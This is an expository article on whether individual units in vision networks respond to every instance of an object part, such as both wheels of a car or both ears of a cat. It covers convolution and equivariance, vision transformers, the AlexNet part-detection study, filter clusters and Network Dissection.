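# Whether single units in vision networks detect every instance of an object part in an image

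## What it means for a unit to detect a part everywhere in an image

Image-recognition networks classify a picture as, for example, "car" or "cat" by applying a long chain of simple computations to its pixels. To understand how a trained network does this, researchers often look at the intermediate results one at a time. Some of these track parts of objects. For example, one value rises wherever a picture shows a cat's ear, and another rises on each wheel of a car. High values on both wheels of one car are not enough to show that the network has a wheel detector, because several different computations would produce them. The network may have learned to recognize wheels as a category, or it may only have a small pattern filter, such as one tuned to a dark arc over a pale ground, that matches this particular picture twice.

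### Units, maps and receptive fields

A photograph of a car from the side, with two wheels in view, enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described convolutional networks as the dominant design for almost all recognition and detection tasks. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small blocks of weights, called filters, over its input. Training sets these weights. At every position, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. A function called the ReLU then sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results for each filter form a new grid, called a feature map, arranged by position. A layer has many filters, so it produces many maps, or channels, which the next layer takes as its input.

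A unit is one such channel or, in other kinds of network, one learned feature whose response researchers can measure at each position in the image. In the photograph of the car, a wheel unit's map would stay near zero over the sky, the road and the doors, and rise at the two wheels. This is a multi-instance response, meaning that one unit responds strongly to two or more instances of the same part.

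The literature uses the word "neuron" inconsistently. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, note that some researchers use it for a whole filter with its map, while others mean a single position in that map. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in the course slides *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, follow the single-position usage, in which each neuron in a layer detects the same feature at a different location. Under that usage, no neuron could fire on both wheels, since the two responses belong to two neurons with the same weights. Whether one neuron can respond to both wheels therefore depends on the definition. Using "unit" for the whole channel avoids this ambiguity.

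Each response depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. *Convolutions for Images*, part of D2L's online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which each response of a two-by-two filter depends on four pixels. If a second two-by-two filter is applied to the first one's output, each of its responses depends on nine pixels of the image. Receptive fields grow slowly this way, and after ten layers of three-by-three filters they are only 21 pixels across. Pooling makes them grow faster. It replaces each small neighbourhood of a map with its maximum or average, which shrinks the map, so every later filter covers more of the image. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically responds to edges, later layers to arrangements of edges, and layers above those to parts of familiar objects and then to whole objects. If a network has a wheel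 unit, it would be in a layer whose receptive fields are large enough to contain a wheel.

### Why a filter fires twice

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. LeCun and colleagues reason that a pattern that can appear in one part of an image could appear anywhere, so it makes sense to look for it everywhere with one set of weights. Weight sharing also keeps the number of weights small. The chapter *Convolutional Networks* in Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) compares two ways of finding vertical edges in a picture 320 pixels wide and 280 tall. A filter needs two weights, while a layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions would need over eight billion, nearly all of them zero.

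A one-dimensional example is a row of ten pixels with two bright bars, to which we apply the filter (-1, 0, 1). At each position, the filter covers three pixels and subtracts the left one from the right one. The middle pixel has no effect.

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Filter (-1, 0, 1), before the ReLU | 1 1 -1 -1 1 1 -1 -1 |
| Filter (-1, 0, 1), after the ReLU | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
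| Mirrored filter (1, 0, -1), after the ReLU | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 |

The unit fires on the left edge of both bars and on neither right edge. Nobody had to teach it about the second bar; the same arithmetic ran there on the same numbers. The right edges are the mirror image of the left ones, and for those the network needs another filter. (The example follows the convention of deep learning, which slides the filter as written. Convolution in the strict mathematical sense flips it first and would swap the two results.)

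In a two-dimensional example, D2L applies the filter (1, -1) to a white picture with a black band down the middle. The output is +1 all along the white-to-black edge, -1 along the black-to-white edge and 0 everywhere else, so a ReLU would erase the second edge. If the picture is turned on its side, the output is zero everywhere. Convolution automatically repeats a filter's response wherever the same pattern appears, but it doesn't automatically make the filter respond to mirrored or rotated versions of that pattern.

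The general property is equivariance to translation. A function f is equivariant to a shift g if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), meaning that shifting the image and then computing the feature map gives the same result as computing the map and then shifting it. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) points out that every layer preserves this property, so a stack of layers does too. Border effects are an exception, and *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan, 2020) found that a network can use them to pick up absolute position. Otherwise, a unit deep in the network repeats its response across positions just as an edge filter in the first layer does. This property doesn't cover rotations and reflections, so *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* introduces a generalised convolution that includes them.

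Pooling makes the guarantee approximate. Kainz notes in his lecture slides, *Deep Learning*, that taking maxima breaks exact equivariance. For example, if the response to the bars is 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0, keeping the larger value in each pair gives 1 0 1 0, which still has a gap between the bars. If the signal shifts one pixel to the right, the response becomes 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, which pools to 1 1 1 1, with no gap. Two copies of a part can thus produce somewhat different responses in the same map merely because they fall differently on the pooling grid, so a researcher should not read much into a small difference between the responses to the front and rear wheels.

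The two wheels of a car in profile are nearly shifted copies of one pattern, while the ears of a cat facing the camera are mirror images. Weight sharing alone therefore predicts that a unit that responds to one wheel will also respond to the other, but it doesn't predict this for the ears. A unit that fires on both ears either matches something they have in common, such as an upright tip, or combines earlier units that detect the left and right versions. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports units of the second kind in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Separate units detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and they feed a further unit that responds to both.

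The guarantee of equal responses covers only patterns that are identical over a unit's whole receptive field. A car's front wheel sits under a headlight and a bonnet, and its rear wheel under a boot. This makes no difference to an edge filter, whose receptive field is small. But if a deep unit's receptive field takes in half the car, the two wheels are different inputs, and an equally high response to both shows some tolerance of surroundings. A response to both wheels therefore proves almost nothing in the first layer and a little more in deeper layers.

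### Local computation, global use

A global detector here means a unit that responds to a part wherever and however often it appears, across sides, poses and objects, and to little else. Much of the confusion about multi-instance responses comes from treating "global detector" and "local filter" as mutually exclusive. "Local" describes how much of the image enters into one response, while "global" describes which cases raise the response, over all positions and all images. A convolutional unit can be both because it repeats one local computation across the whole image. If any convolutional unit is a global detector of wheels, it is because that local computation happens to distinguish wheels from everything else.

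A unit can detect a narrow pattern, a broad kind of part, or something in between. A very narrow filter matches one look of one wheel at one size. A very broad unit responds to cartwheels, bicycle wheels and car wheels from any angle, but not to dinner plates. Both would activate in two places on the photograph of the car.

An equal response to wheels at two places in an image would be more significant in a network without weight sharing. Olah and colleagues note that the first layer of a fully connected network, in which every connection has its own weight, learns the same edge filters repeatedly at different positions. A unit in such a network would have to learn the wheel pattern separately at each place, which would need explaining. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so the equal response is expected.

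### Four questions about a wheel unit

The claim that a unit detects a part everywhere bundles together four questions, which need different tests:

1. Does the unit fire on all instances of the part in an image?
2. Does it stay silent on lookalikes?
3. Does it carry over to other sides, poses and object classes?
4. Does the rest of the network use the repeated response?

To test whether a unit fires on every wheel, a researcher has to count the wheels in each picture and, because responses are graded, choose a threshold. If the second bar in the example had a brightness of 0.4, the filter would return 0.4 there, and the threshold would determine whether the unit "detects both bars". The same is true of a rear wheel in shadow. A useless unit can also pass this test, because a map that is high at every position covers all the wheels.

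Requiring silence on lookalikes rules out that useless unit, and small filters fail this requirement first. The filter (-1, 0, 1) measures the rise in brightness from left to right, so the name "left edge of a bar" fits it only on some signals, such as the one with two bars. It gives the same response at the edge in 0 0 1 1 1 1, a step up with no bar. In 1 1 0 0 1 1, a dark bar on a bright ground, it fires on the bar's right edge and not its left. In his course slides, *Convolutions*, Fleuret applies the similar filter (-1, 1) to a ramp that climbs steadily from 0 to 4 and gets a response of 1 at every step, the same as for a sharp edge of height 1. A collection of signals with only bright bars would not reveal any of this. Likewise, someone who shows a wheel unit only photographs of cars will not learn how it responds to clock faces, plates and round headlights.

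To detect a part across new sides, poses and classes, a unit has to respond to more varied shapes, which makes it harder to exclude other objects. A wheel seen at an angle is an ellipse, and a bicycle wheel has thin spokes and no hubcap. If training loosens a unit enough to respond to these, it may respond to a dinner plate too. LeCun and colleagues call the general problem the selectivity–invariance dilemma. Their example is the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two Samoyeds in different poses can differ more in their pixels than a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose, yet a good feature has to respond similarly to the two Samoyeds and differently to the wolf. LeCun and colleagues credit depth with resolving the dilemma, since each layer can add some selectivity and some invariance. Their claim is about the representation as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether any single unit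 becomes both selective and invariant or whether the network uses many units that each detect a narrow range of wheels.

Whether the network uses the repeated response depends on the layers after the unit. A later filter could respond to cars in profile by having positive weights at two places, one for the left wheel and one for the right, and for that filter the second wheel would matter. If the network instead reduces the map to its single highest value, the second wheel has no effect. Researchers can test whether a network uses a unit by intervening on it. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a scene classifier in which removing a single unit associated with snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. This shows that the network relied on the unit, but not that it used the response at more than one place, because the experimenters switched off the whole map.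 A network that needed only one patch of snow would also have lost accuracy. To test the repeated response, they would have to silence the unit on one wheel, leave it active on the other and check whether the classification changes.

### Responding to a kind and telling instances apart

A unit can respond to every wheel in a picture in the same way, without telling one wheel from another. Detecting every wheel and telling the wheels apart are separate abilities, and for convolution they conflict. Novotny, Albanie and colleagues (2018) worked this out in *Semi-convolutional Operators for Instance Segmentation* for networks that try to label each pixel with the individual object it belongs to. The labels, in practice short lists of numbers, can be arbitrary as long as pixels of the same object get similar labels and pixels of different objects get clearly different ones.

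The proof uses a signal in the shape of an endless row of identical triangles, with a peak of height 1 at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, where each triangle counts as one object. Because the surroundings of every peak are the same, an operator that is local and treats all positions alike must return the same colour at every peak, so it cannot give each object its own colour. Yet a trivial operator of the same type finds every object by outputting 1 wherever the signal equals 1, which marks the centre of each triangle. Equal inputs give equal outputs, which is why the operator finds all the copies and also why it cannot distinguish them.

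The remedy is to give the convolution each pixel's coordinate, the only information it lacked. In the same example, the local height and slope of the signal determine how far a pixel is from the peak of its triangle, and in which direction. Adding that displacement to the pixel's coordinate gives every pixel of the triangle around 4 the label 4, and every pixel of the triangle around 6 the label 6.

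Novotny and colleagues then trained a truncated convolutional network on an image of identical dots in a regular grid and sorted the resulting colours into as many groups as there were dots. The groups were close to random without coordinates but matched the dots almost perfectly with them. The gain was much smaller on real images. Adding the method to Mask R-CNN, a leading segmentation system of the time, raised average precision (a detection score from 0 to 100) from 40.1 to 41.2 on the PASCAL VOC photographs and from 55.9 to 56.9 on microscope images of worms. This is surely partly because Mask R-CNN already puts each candidate object in its own box. Novotny and colleagues also give two general reasons why the dilemma is milder in practice. The receptive fields of most networks cover nearly the whole image, and real objects seldom have exact copies. People, for instance, wear different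 clothes.

A wheel unit should respond the same way to front and rear wheels, because its job is to detect wheels in general. Its feature map still has a separate peak for each wheel, so a later layer or a researcher can count them if the wheels are far enough apart that the peaks don't merge. But two peaks are not evidence that the network represents one particular wheel as distinct from the other.

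### What changes with attention

Vision transformers, which spread from about 2020, drop the sliding filter after the first step. A transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then update these vectors through attention. From each patch's vector the network computes three others: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of patch i with the keys of all the patches, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

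$$\text{update}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The dimension of the query and key vectors is d, and the softmax turns scores into weights. The sum runs over all patches in the image, so even in the first layer each patch's receptive field is the whole image.

Attention can move information between patches, so a feature's response at one patch need not come from what that patch shows. In the photograph of the car, the patch over the door can put most of its attention weight on the two wheel patches and take in their content, and a "wheel" feature may then respond strongly on the door. High responses on both wheels are ambiguous too. The feature may be detecting a wheel at each patch, or the evidence may come from one clearly visible wheel, with attention carrying it to the other patch, where the wheel is a dark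 smudge. A convolutional network with modest receptive fields would rule out the second explanation, because the filter at one wheel would not reach the other. In a transformer, researchers have to test for it, for instance by covering one wheel and checking whether the response at the other remains.

A transformer still shares weights across the image, since it computes queries, keys and values with the same weights at every patch. But it also gives each patch information about its position, without which two patches with identical pixels would receive identical updates. Novotny's team had to add this information to convolution. Because a transformer has it from the start, it could in principle distinguish identical copies at different positions.

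Several studies have tested whether transformers encode that two patches belong to the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) introduced the usual test, in which a small classifier reads the vectors of two patches and estimates the probability that both lie on the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, reports that such classifiers are highly accurate overall, but that the signal weakens as the patches get farther apart and separates two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) found a better signal in attention. In eight pretrained transformers, patches of one bus tended to attend to a common region of the image, and patches of a second bus to another. Groups formed from this pattern scored 0.615 for agreement with the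 true objects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Groups formed from the final-layer vectors scored 0.289 and tended to merge objects of the same category.

The final-layer vectors mainly encode what kind of object is present. Information about which individual object it is appears more strongly in the attention pattern, at least in the parts the study selected. A feature read from patch vectors is therefore more likely to mean "bus" than "this bus". The evidence for parts is weaker, because these experiments concern whole objects. Singal finds that the same-object signal groups parts with their wholes, so the front and rear wheels of one car count as belonging together, and a classifier can get this right without distinguishing the two wheels.

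## Wheels and ears in AlexNet: filters tested as part detectors

Early claims that convolutional networks learn to detect parts rested mostly on researchers looking at a few images where a filter responded strongly and noticing that all of them showed the same part, such as a wheel. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) instead tested each filter as a detector for each of 105 parts. They counted how many of the labelled wheels, ears, heads and other parts it located, and how often it fired on something else.

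They mainly studied AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2012. They used a version that other researchers had trained further to detect the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. AlexNet is long obsolete, so its scores are only of historical interest, but the method is still a good guide to what such a test can establish about repeated parts.

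The labels came from PASCAL-Part, a dataset that adds outlines of object parts to the PASCAL photographs. It distinguished a car's front-left wheel from its back-left wheel, but the team merged such labels into one, "car wheel", and drew a box around each labelled wheel. The merged label covers every wheel, so a filter that responded only to front wheels would miss about half the instances. The team also dropped very small parts and parts with only about ten examples, which left 105 parts from 16 object classes.

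Researchers still use part labels of this kind. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tests vision-language models on a newer set of PASCAL labels with 194 part classes. For each part in each image, it reports only the best patch's value, so a model gains little from recognizing a second ear. The AlexNet test is stricter about detecting every instance of a part.

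### From a feature map to a set of boxes

The procedure counts every local maximum of a feature map as a detection, however low, and the height of the peak is the detection's score. In a side-view photograph of a bicycle, a filter's map might have a high peak at each wheel and a low one at the pedals, which makes three detections. If the filter responded only weakly to the rear wheel, that peak would still count, but with a low score.

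Each detection needs a box that the researchers can compare with the labels. The obvious choice is the receptive field, but in layer 5 this covers most of the object and is always square, so it fits an ear or a leg badly. The team therefore trained a regressor, a simple formula that predicts the part's true box from the peak. They trained a separate one for every pair of filter and part, using peaks whose receptive field was centred inside a labelled instance:

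$$G'_x = x + d_x(\gamma), \quad G'_y = y + d_y(\gamma), \quad G'_w = d_w(\gamma), \quad G'_h = d_h(\gamma)$$

Here x and y are the centre of the receptive field, and the four values of G' are the centre coordinates, width and height of the predicted box. The vector γ contains the position of the receptive field's centre and the map's values at the peak and its eight neighbours. Each d is a weighted sum of the entries of γ. The fit gives strong peaks more weight than weak ones.

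After removing duplicates, the researchers counted a box as correct if its IoU with any labelled instance of the part was at least 0.4, and as a false alarm otherwise. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a box of exactly the right size can be off to one side by about 43 per cent of its width and still pass.

The best single filter for each part reached a mean AP of 6.1 in layer 5 without the regressor and 19.0 with it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues reason that a filter deserves credit if it fires at the same relative place on many instances, even when its receptive field doesn't fit the part. That seems fair, but it means that a filter that responds only to the bottom of a tyre can count as a wheel detector. The team did find filters like this, which specialize in one region of a bicycle wheel.

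AP is computed by ranking the detections from all images by score and going down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all labelled instances located so far). AP is the average precision over all levels of recall, with precision counted as zero at levels the filter never reaches. For example, if two photographs show four bicycle wheels in total, a filter might respond to the front wheels with 9 and 8, to the pedals with 5 and 4, and to the rear wheels with 3 and 2. The precision at each newly located wheel is 1, 1, 3/5 and 4/6, so the AP is just over 80. If the filter never responded to the rear wheels, its AP would be at most 50. A very high AP therefore shows that a filter locates most instances, but not that it responds to them equally.

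### Good on wheels, poor on ears

The scores vary widely between parts. The table gives the AP of the best single filter in each layer, and the last column gives the AP of the best combination of layer-5 filters the team found.

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| Person head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
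| Cat head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Horse ear | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| Mean of 105 parts | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 | 24.2 |

One first-layer filter scores 73.0 AP for bottle bodies, even though it covers a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels and cannot recognize a bottle. The team fed the network crops around single objects, and the body of a bottle nearly fills such a crop, so the regressor can draw the right box around almost any peak. Some of the AP therefore comes from the crop and the regressor, and the first-layer score gives a rough idea of how much. The layer-5 filter for bicycle wheels is impressive relative to this baseline, scoring 57.1 against 14.2 in the first layer. The best filter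 for cat ears also improves a lot on its first-layer counterpart, but it is still a bad detector.

Size explains much of the difference in AP between parts, with a correlation of 0.7 between AP and a part's average size relative to its object. The exceptions are bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and human heads, which have an AP of about 60 despite taking up around 20 per cent of the object. These parts also matter for recognizing the object. The researchers blacked out one part at a time and measured how far the network's score for the correct class fell. Parts that caused a larger drop tended to have higher AP, with a correlation of 0.65.

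AlexNet's last convolutional layer, layer 5, seems to represent cat ears weakly overall, at least at the accuracy this test demands, rather than having separate filters for left and right ears. Separate filters were another possible explanation for the ear scores because a cat's ears are roughly mirror images, so a filter may respond to only one of them. A filter that located every left ear and nothing else would get an AP of about 50 under the merged label. But combining a clean filter for left ears with one for right ears should have produced a score far above either, and the best combination of ten filters added only 2.8 points.

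The network's training task also affected the results. Combinations of layer-5 filters reached a mean AP of 24.2 in the AlexNet trained to detect objects, 23.2 in one trained only to classify images, and 18.1 in one trained to recognize scenes such as beaches, where parts of objects matter less. VGG-16, a deeper network from 2014, reached 26.1 when trained to detect objects, so extra depth brought only a small improvement.

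### Combining filters with a genetic algorithm

A single filter may capture only one appearance of a part, such as a wheel seen from the side. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore searched for sets of filters that work well together. They wrote each set as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per filter, and pooled the detections of the filters marked 1. With 256 filters there are far too many sets to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. It started from 200 random strings, each selecting about five filters. Over 100 generations, it kept the strings with high average precision (AP), then mixed and mutated them.

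The selected sets were larger than the initial ones, averaging 19 filters in layer 5. Taking the same number of individually best filters gave a mean AP of 18.8, slightly worse than the single best filter alone, because the top filters tended to respond to the same appearance and add false alarms. The genetic algorithm tended to select filters that complement one another, and more than half of its selections were not among the individually best. Using all 256 filters lowered the mean AP to 9.2.

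One of the team's examples is a blue car with three visible wheels, one of which looks much smaller than the others. The filters that performed best individually located two of the wheels but didn't put a tight box around the small one. The set of filters chosen by the genetic algorithm located all three. If it takes several filters to find all the wheels on one car, a network that detects every wheel may have no single unit that does.

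### Why 34 parts emerge by one count and 71 by another

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues summarized the results with two counts, both for combinations of filters rather than single filters. They considered a part to have emerged in the network if the best combination in layer 5 had an AP above 30, a threshold they called generous, and 34 of the 105 parts met it. For 71 parts, a combination reached a recall above 50 per cent, regardless of false alarms.

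At least 37 parts have a combination that locates more than half of the instances but has an AP no higher than 30. For a combination with a recall of 60 per cent and an AP of 30, precision averages only about one half over the recall levels it reaches. Some of its false alarms may be badly fitting boxes on the right part, but the gap between recall and AP is mostly due to these filters also firing on many other things. The team concluded that the network contains only weak part detectors, since even the combinations that cover a part well don't fire exclusively on it.

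Of the two counts, 34 deserves more trust. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores that researchers use to judge whether a description such as "wheel" fits a unit. One check deletes half of the labels for the concept at random. A sound score should then drop, because the remaining labels cover only half of the concept. Recall, the share of labelled cases that activate the unit, dropped for only 46 per cent of real units and for none of the simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. (The paper calls this score "precision" because it treats the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction.) Recall can stay high even when the labels are too narrow. For example, a unit that fires on all pets gets a perfect score as a cat detector because it fires on every cat.

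The nearest equivalent of AP did much better. It passed on real units. On simulated units, it narrowly missed the 90 per cent pass mark in a second check that adds false labels, failing only where exactly half of the cases had the concept. These checks didn't involve boxes, so the results don't carry over exactly, but ignoring false alarms causes the same problem. An alternative is to score the overlap between a unit's active pixels and the labelled region, as the Network Dissection method does.

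Even the count of 34 probably overstates how selective the filters are. For each part, the team tested filters only on crops of the object it belongs to. A bicycle-wheel filter could be penalised for firing on the pedals or the saddle, but not for firing on similar shapes in other scenes. The network had also seen the test images in training. The researchers deliberately chose these conditions to favour the emergence of parts, so that a low count would be informative.

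### What people see in the strongest responses

PASCAL-Part lacks labels for many parts, such as door handles, so a filter could reliably detect something that has no label. To catch these cases, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked two expert annotators to judge all 256 filters of layer 5 on each of the 16 object classes, 4,096 questions in all. For each question, an annotator saw the ten crops with the highest activations, with the active regions highlighted, and said whether the highlights covered the same concept in at least seven of them. On the classes that both annotators judged, they picked the same type of answer 79 per cent of the time.

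On average, only 7 per cent of the filters, or about 18 of 256, matched a part of a given class, and several of those 18 could match the same part. Another 3 per cent matched background such as grass or road. About 10 per cent matched something else, most often a colour or texture, but sometimes a region such as that between a dog's eyes and nose, or legs and beak together. Most of the rest had no consistent meaning that the annotators could name.

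By this test, 59 of the labelled parts emerged instead of 34. The annotators also named 29 parts that have no label in PASCAL-Part, including the hub, the spokes and the tyre of a bicycle. The researchers attribute the higher count to the easier test, which uses only the ten images per class that activate the filter most strongly and ignores its response to the others. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based only on strong activations fail their second check completely. Doubling a concept's labels by adding random false ones didn't lower any unit's score. In their example about pets, "animal" also gets a perfect score, since every image that activates the unit shows an animal. Similarly, ten crops with highlighted wheels could come from a filter that fires on all wheels, only on wheels with spokes, or only on the larger wheel in each picture.

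The experiments give some evidence that wheel filters generalize across objects. The genetic algorithm selected some of the same filters for several classes, and these filters had high AP for corresponding parts of different objects, such as car wheels and bicycle wheels. The two kinds of wheel look different enough that a filter that works on both is more than a template for one of them. This is probably the study's best evidence for something like a general wheel detector. However, the filters could still be responding to a texture or simple curve that both wheels share, and some researchers have interpreted repeated responses this way.

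Another filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. If tested only on crops of cars, it would wrongly look like a wheel detector. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it responds to several things at once, possibly because of some higher-order pattern that people don't notice. All three parts are where the object meets the ground, which may explain why the filter responds to them.

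The team also tested which filters the network relies on by setting each filter's whole map to zero and measuring the change in the class score. On average, only nine filters in layer 5 mattered much for a given class, and about 40 per cent of these matched a part. The average score was 69.2, and it fell by 48.6 when those nine were removed together and by 28.8 when all the others were removed. The network clearly uses some of its part filters. But switching off a whole map cannot show whether the response to a second wheel contributed to the score, and the same limitation applies to the snow unit that Feucht and Bau describe.

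### How often one filter detects both wheels

Neither AP nor recall directly measures how often a filter fires on both wheels of the same bicycle, because each metric pools the instances from all images. A filter that locates 80 of the 100 wheels on 50 bicycles might locate both wheels on 40 bicycles and neither on ten, or it might miss one wheel on each of 20.

Recall does limit the possibilities. Suppose that every image has exactly two instances, and let b be the share of images where the filter locates both and s the share where it locates exactly one. Then

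$$r = b + \frac{s}{2}, \qquad b + s \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2r - 1 \le b \le r$$

The filter reaches the upper limit when it always locates both instances or neither, so that s is zero, and the lower limit when it never misses both. With r = 0.8, it locates both in 60 to 80 per cent of the images. If its successes on the two wheels were independent, the share would be 0.8 squared, or 64 per cent.

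At a recall of 50 per cent, the share of pairs in which both parts are detected can be as low as zero, so the criterion that 71 parts met guarantees almost nothing about pairs. A combination of filters could meet it by locating one ear of every cat and almost never the other.

Images with only one visible wheel widen the range. For example, if 50 bicycle images show two wheels and 50 show one, a filter that locates 120 of the 150 wheels again has a recall of 80 per cent. If each of the 30 missed wheels is in a different two-wheel image, the filter locates both wheels in 20 of those 50 images, or 40 per cent. If all the missed wheels are in one-wheel images, it locates both wheels in every two-wheel image.

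Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report that combinations of filters reached recalls of up to 80 per cent for bicycle wheels, car doors and dog heads. In such a combination, one filter may locate the front wheel and another the rear one. Single filters reached considerably lower recall. A single filter's AP still sets a minimum for its recall, because precision cannot exceed 1 and AP therefore cannot be much higher than recall. The best layer-5 filter for bicycle wheels had an AP of 57.1, so its recall was at least 57 per cent. If every image showed two wheels, the filter located both in at least 14 per cent of them. The true share is probably much higher, but the published numbers don't establish it. They also don't show how the filter behaves with several bicycles in view, because each crop was centred on one object.

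### Clusters of activity across filters

The gain from combining filters raises the possibility that networks don't represent parts in single filters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had hypothesised in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* that networks represent a part by a pattern of activity across many filters. They collected the responses of all filters at each position of a layer into one vector and scaled it to length one. They then grouped similar vectors from many images of one type of object, such as cars, into clusters. Each cluster became a part detector, which fires wherever a position's vector is close enough to the cluster's centre.

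One study tested a VGG-16, trained to classify images, on labelled points of six kinds of vehicle. It too merged the four wheels of a car into one label. For car wheels, the best single filter had an average precision (AP) of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best cluster 0.92, and a classifier trained on labelled examples 0.97. Clusters had a larger advantage on motorbike wheels, where the best cluster had an AP of 0.75 and the best single filter 0.60. On a second dataset with 35 labelled car parts, the mean AP was 0.53 for clusters and 0.36 for single filters.

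These scores are much higher than those in the AlexNet study, where even combinations of filters reached an AP of only about 39 out of 100 for car wheels. Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its centre lay within about 56 pixels of the labelled point, in crops whose shorter side was 224 pixels. They didn't require a box of the right size. In a crop 500 pixels wide, the accepted circles around two wheels could cover up to 18 per cent of the area.

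Under this looser standard, the single filter does fairly well on repeated wheels. An AP of 0.86 implies a recall of at least about 86 per cent, so if every image showed two wheels, the filter would have located both in at least 72 per cent of them. The cluster's AP of 0.92 puts that minimum at 84 per cent. The case for using a population of filters is stronger for parts such as headlights and rear lights, where the best single filter scored 0.38 and 0.19.

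Many clusters also responded to two or more parts that look alike, such as the side and front windows of a car, so a cluster is not necessarily a cleaner detector of one kind of part. Most parts had several clusters, typically for different regions of the part. *DeepVoting* (2018) built on this work. It takes local visual cues from the same depth of VGG and combines them as votes for where a part is, using the spatial relationship between cue and part. The evidence comes from several places, so no single unit has to recognize the whole part. *DeepVoting* detected partly hidden parts better than Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector.

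Wang and colleagues also built separate clusters for each object class, so their results don't show whether one cluster covers the wheels of both cars and bicycles. When they divided the car images into five groups by viewing direction and took the best group for each part, mean AP rose from 0.38 to 0.58 for single filters and from 0.45 to 0.67 for clusters. Both kinds of detector work much better from some angles than from others, which the researchers interpret as a lack of viewpoint invariance in the network. Two wheels on the same side of a car share a viewpoint, so a unit can locate both without being able to recognize a wheel from every angle.

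## Network Dissection: matching units to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that measures how well the region of an image where a unit responds strongly overlaps the region labelled "ear", "wheel" or "sky". Unlike the AlexNet study, it doesn't use boxes. Much of the later work on naming single units either extends the method or disputes its results.

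### How a unit gets its name

The 2017 version uses Broden, a collection of images that merges five labelled datasets, including PASCAL-Part. The labels cover 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, and most of them mark individual pixels. The method names a unit in five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all images, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed.
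3. Scale each map up to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. Compute the IoU between the active pixels and the labelled pixels of each concept.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The score of unit k for concept c is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where M_k(x) is the set of active pixels in image x and L_c(x) is the set of pixels with label c. The sums run over the dataset before the division, leaving out images that have no labels of the concept's type, such as images without any part labels. The result is a single number for each pair of unit and concept.

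Broden drops words like "left" and "top" from its labels. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit therefore cannot get a high score for "leg" by responding only to left legs, or only to the legs of cats. In this respect the test is harder than the one on AlexNet, which covered each part on only one type of object.

Network Dissection also counts a unit's weaker responses, which a person looking only at its ten strongest images would miss. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a unit that people labelled "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images. The method labelled it "ceiling" because the unit was active on many ceilings in the rest of a sample of 1,000 images.

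That paper applied the method to networks that generate images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, then used it on both a classifier and a generator. Both papers replaced the human labels with those of a segmentation network, a model that assigns labels to every pixel, and both changed the thresholds:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
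|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | People | Segmentation network | Segmentation network |
| Active pixels | Top 0.5% of the unit's values | Values above a threshold fitted to each pair of unit and concept | Top 1% of the unit's values |
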